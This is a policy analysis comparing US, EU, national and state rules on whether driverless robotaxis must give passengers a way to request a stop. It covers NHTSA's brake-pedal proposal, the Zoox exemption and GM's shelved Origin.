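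The proposal's rule on warning lights is hard to reconcile with this. NHTSA wants the brake warning light to be visible from every seat in a vehicle without manual controls. Some companies objected that only the automated driving system needs the information, but The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* quotes NHTSA as tentatively disagreeing. NHTSA thinks passengers need the warning to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. Passengers can refuse to ride if they see the light before setting off, but if they see it at 100 km/h, they can do very little unless there is also some way to stop.

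### A brake lever could bring back the pedal

The proposal depends on the meaning of "manually operated driving controls", which NHTSA defined in 2022 as, roughly, controls that an occupant can use to steer the vehicle or manage its speed by hand or foot, continuously and in real time. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026), a similar proposal about gear selectors, relies on the same term.

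A button that someone presses once to request a stop is almost certainly not a driving control in this sense. A lever that brakes harder the further someone pulls it is more difficult to classify. If it counted as a driving control, the vehicle would no longer qualify for the exception, and the manufacturer would have to fit a foot pedal as well. That legal risk might deter a company from giving passengers or firefighters a direct brake control. NHTSA could remove the risk in a sentence or two by stating that an emergency brake doesn't turn a driverless vehicle into one with manual controls.

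### Why NHTSA might want to wait

A federal safety standard has to be objective, meaning that two laboratories testing the same vehicle should reach the same result. This is straightforward when testing stopping distance but harder when testing how a vehicle responds to a stop request. If a standard required the automated driving system to stop "in the safest available place", one tester might prefer a narrow shoulder 200 metres ahead and another a petrol station a kilometre away.

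A poor standard could also do harm. If NHTSA required every vehicle to stop within five seconds of a press, vehicles on motorways would have to stop in their lane, where stopping for a false alarm can cause a crash. If NHTSA waited until it had standards for how an automated driving system should drive, it could deal with the button and the stopping manoeuvre together.

Parts of a stop control are already easy to test. A laboratory can check whether every passenger can reach the button, whether the vehicle acknowledges a press within a second and whether the button works without a mobile connection. It could also time how long the vehicle takes to pull over on a test track with an empty shoulder. None of these tests requires NHTSA to decide where a vehicle should stop on a crowded bridge. The difficulty of writing a complete rule is therefore a weak reason to have no rule when the brake pedal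 is removed.

On the day it published the brake proposal, NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme that might have taught it more about these controls. Companies would have reported on their vehicles and disclosed some information publicly in return for possible exemptions from safety standards. NHTSA concluded that few would join. Crowell & Moring report that one industry group had warned that the burden of reporting would outweigh the programme's benefits, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be compulsory.

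### Still only a proposal

NHTSA had only begun to change the rule when some trade publications reported the change as if it had already happened. J. J. Keller's *Commonsense update to AV brake pedal requirements* (2026) states that NHTSA "recently removed" the pedal requirement, and Transport Topics' *NHTSA considers ending steering wheel mandate for robotaxis* makes the same mistake. NHTSA (2026) later gave the public an extra 30 days to comment, until 26 August, at the request of the law firm Varnum. AAMVA and the transport unions objected on the last day.

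No final rule on brakes seems to have been issued by mid-November. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a round-up dated 19 November, mentions a new proposal on lighting and a workshop on automated driving planned for early December, but no final rule on brakes. Until there is one, a company that wants to leave out the brake pedal needs an exemption or some other legal basis.

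Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* reported in October that Tesla's Cybercab was under a safety investigation because it lacks traditional controls. The outcome could clarify what the current rules require before NHTSA finishes changing them.

### The Zoox exemption

Zoox sought an exemption. NHTSA had earlier given it permission only for a demonstration programme, on the conditions that it operate only listed vehicles and not charge for rides. Zoox needed a broader exemption to run a business, and NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on Zoox's application in March.

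NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It covers parts of eight standards:

- No. 103, windscreen defrosting and demisting;
- No. 104, windscreen wiping and washing;
- No. 108, lamps and reflectors;
- No. 111, rear visibility;
- No. 135, brakes;
- No. 201, protection of occupants who hit the interior;
- No. 205, window glass;
- No. 208, protection of occupants in a crash.

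Federal law limits this kind of exemption to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period. Press accounts give different figures mainly because some add the two years together, as in the Transport Topics headline *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Zoox can't save its first-year allowance and deploy 5,000 vehicles in the second year.

The main condition is what NHTSA calls enhanced oversight. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as Zoox's technology matures, instead of approving everything at once. States can also require permits. According to InsideEVs, Zoox would need them from two California agencies before it could charge for rides there.

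NHTSA's summary of the grant includes no condition about passengers stopping the vehicle. The agency had a good deal of information about how the vehicle works, since the public file on the application includes the owner's manual, an emergency response guide and training material for first responders. It exempted the vehicle even though it has no brake pedal. Under the company's 2025 rider manual, staff confirm a passenger's request before the vehicle pulls over.

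NHTSA did not necessarily endorse that arrangement, because the legal test was whether the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. A regulator applying this test can weigh the missing pedal against everything else about the vehicle without deciding whether a button on a screen is an adequate replacement. If passengers reported that staff were slow to confirm their requests, NHTSA could still use the Operational Authorizations to make a faster response a condition of letting Zoox expand.

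### General Motors' Origin

Unlike Zoox, General Motors did not get an answer in time to start a business. In January 2020 its robotaxi company, Cruise, presented the Origin, a box-shaped electric vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, in which passengers would face each other. GM asked NHTSA for an exemption in February 2022 and was still waiting in July 2024, when it shelved the vehicle. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, said that using the next Chevrolet Bolt instead would avoid the regulatory uncertainty caused by the Origin's unusual design. GM recorded a charge of roughly $600 million.

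The uncertainty predated the Origin. In May 2019, eight months before the vehicle's debut, NHTSA (2019) began asking the public how it could test vehicles without traditional controls.

The Origin's failure was not due only to NHTSA. Cruise lost its California permits after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. A quick exemption might only have let Cruise build more vehicles it couldn't use.

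A company can't easily add a pedal to a vehicle like the Origin after designing it. Someone has to sit facing forwards within reach of the pedal, so the seat, crash protection and cabin shape all have to change. A stop button is much easier to add. Suppose NHTSA required one in 2028 and fitting it to an existing vehicle cost $1,000, which seems high. Zoox would pay at most $5 million for all 5,000 vehicles that its exemption could cover. Uncertainty about buttons probably can't ruin a vehicle the way uncertainty about pedals can, so saving companies money is a weak reason for NHTSA to delay a decision on buttons.

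### The European rule

The clearest requirement for a passenger stop control is in EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Passengers must have a means of requesting a minimal risk manoeuvre, the manoeuvre by which an ADS brings the vehicle to its minimal risk condition. The vehicle then has to do roughly the following:

1. It tells passengers and other road users that it is going to stop, for example by switching on its hazard lights.
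2. It slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless there is a severe failure.
3. It stops in the safest possible place, considering the traffic and the road.
4. It stays there until its own checks, or a member of staff, confirm that the reason for stopping has gone.

At 50 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² stops a vehicle in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. Finding a safe place to stop may take much longer, and the regulation sets no time limit for it. The automated driving system may therefore delay the stop, and passengers have no special right to a faster one, even if there is a fire in the vehicle.

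The EU requires driverless vehicles to let passengers request a stop, whereas the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium would accept an emergency call alone. The EU rule also requires a way for passengers to call remote staff if the manufacturer relies on such staff for safety, and a way to get out once the vehicle is stationary.

A company could argue that passengers have made a "request" when they tap a screen, even if staff then refuse it. That would be a strange reading, since the purpose of the request is to stop the vehicle. A regulator could rule it out by requiring the ADS to act on every request unless the passenger cancels it.

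Europe's rule also weakens the case for the United States to wait. The EU only had to establish that passengers must be able to start the manoeuvre. It left the rest, including the button's design and how long the search for a stopping place should take, to engineers and the authorities that approve their vehicles. This doesn't guarantee good buttons, but a company can't comply by giving passengers only a phone number.

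### National and state rules

| Rule | Does it require a passenger stop control? | What must the control do? | May the ADS delay the stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, proposed change to No. 135** | No, although NHTSA expects one | The manufacturer decides | The manufacturer decides |
| **EU Regulation 2022/1426** | Yes | Start a minimal risk manoeuvre | Yes, to reach the safest possible place |
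| **Germany, Road Traffic Act** | Not in the act itself | The act gives the power to stop the vehicle to a technical supervisor | Yes, to take account of traffic |
| **Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024** | Not in the act itself | Permits and later regulations can set conditions | Depends on those conditions |
| **China, national guidelines of 2023** | No clear requirement | The guidelines rely mainly on safety staff | Depends on the company and the city |
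| **California** | No particular control | Companies describe their controls in a passenger safety plan | Yes, under Waymo's approved plan |

Germany wrote its law for driverless vehicles in 2021, a year before the EU regulation. Under its Road Traffic Act, a vehicle enters the minimal risk condition either by itself or because the technical supervisor tells it to. The definition doesn't mention passengers, but the supervisor must contact them without delay when the vehicle stops in this way. Vehicles approved under the EU regulation must also have the passenger control it requires, so the gap in the German act matters less than it used to.

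The British act makes a licensed company responsible for dealing with problems on a journey that has no user-in-charge. This would cover a passenger who wants to get out, but under the act the company can decide how to handle this. The government can set more specific rules in the permits it gives to early passenger services. It planned to bring the rest of the act into force in the second half of 2027. It could copy the EU's requirement without a new law.

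China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023. They let fully driverless taxis run with remote safety staff instead of someone on board, if the city government agrees and there is at least one staff member for every three vehicles. At that ratio, a passenger who calls for help should normally get an answer quickly. But if 100 cars stop at once, as in Wuhan, 34 staff may have to help all the passengers. Even if the phones work, if every passenger needs a five-minute call, the last ones wait about 10 minutes for an answer.

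California's rules focus more on the robotaxi service than on the stop button. Since 2018, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has required a two-way link between passengers and remote staff for use when a failure puts people in danger. The state's Public Utilities Commission requires robotaxi companies to submit a passenger safety plan. Waymo's approved plan includes a Pull Over control and lets the car choose where to stop. Reviewing these plans lets the regulator examine how a control would work in practice before passengers use it, but another company could win approval for something quite different.

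California might be able to require a particular stop control. Federal law generally prevents a state from setting its own vehicle standard where a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance, but no federal standard covers passenger stop controls. A manufacturer could argue that NHTSA deliberately left the matter open so that designs could vary. A court would have to decide, and NHTSA's silence makes the outcome harder to predict.

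### International standards

ISO 22737, an international standard published in 2021, covers automated vehicles that travel on predefined routes at up to 32 km/h, such as campus shuttles. A vehicle braking from that speed at 4 m/s² stops in about ten metres, so a passenger's stop request raises few of the problems it would on a motorway. The standard is voluntary, so a city that wants every shuttle to have a stop button still has to require one by law or in its contract with the operator.

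The United Nations has been working on a regulation for automated driving systems that would go well beyond UN Regulation 157, which assumes a driver in the seat. A UN working group endorsed a draft in January 2026, and the forum that adopts vehicle regulations was due to vote on it in June. Even if adopted then, the regulation would normally not come into force until early 2027, so no robotaxi had to comply with it by late 2026.

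The draft relies heavily on a safety case, in which a manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough. This suits stop controls in one respect, because a company would have to explain what its vehicle does when a passenger wants to get out on a motorway, and an assessor could challenge a bad answer. But two companies could give equally good answers with buttons that look different and do different things, and a passenger who uses both services would have to learn both.
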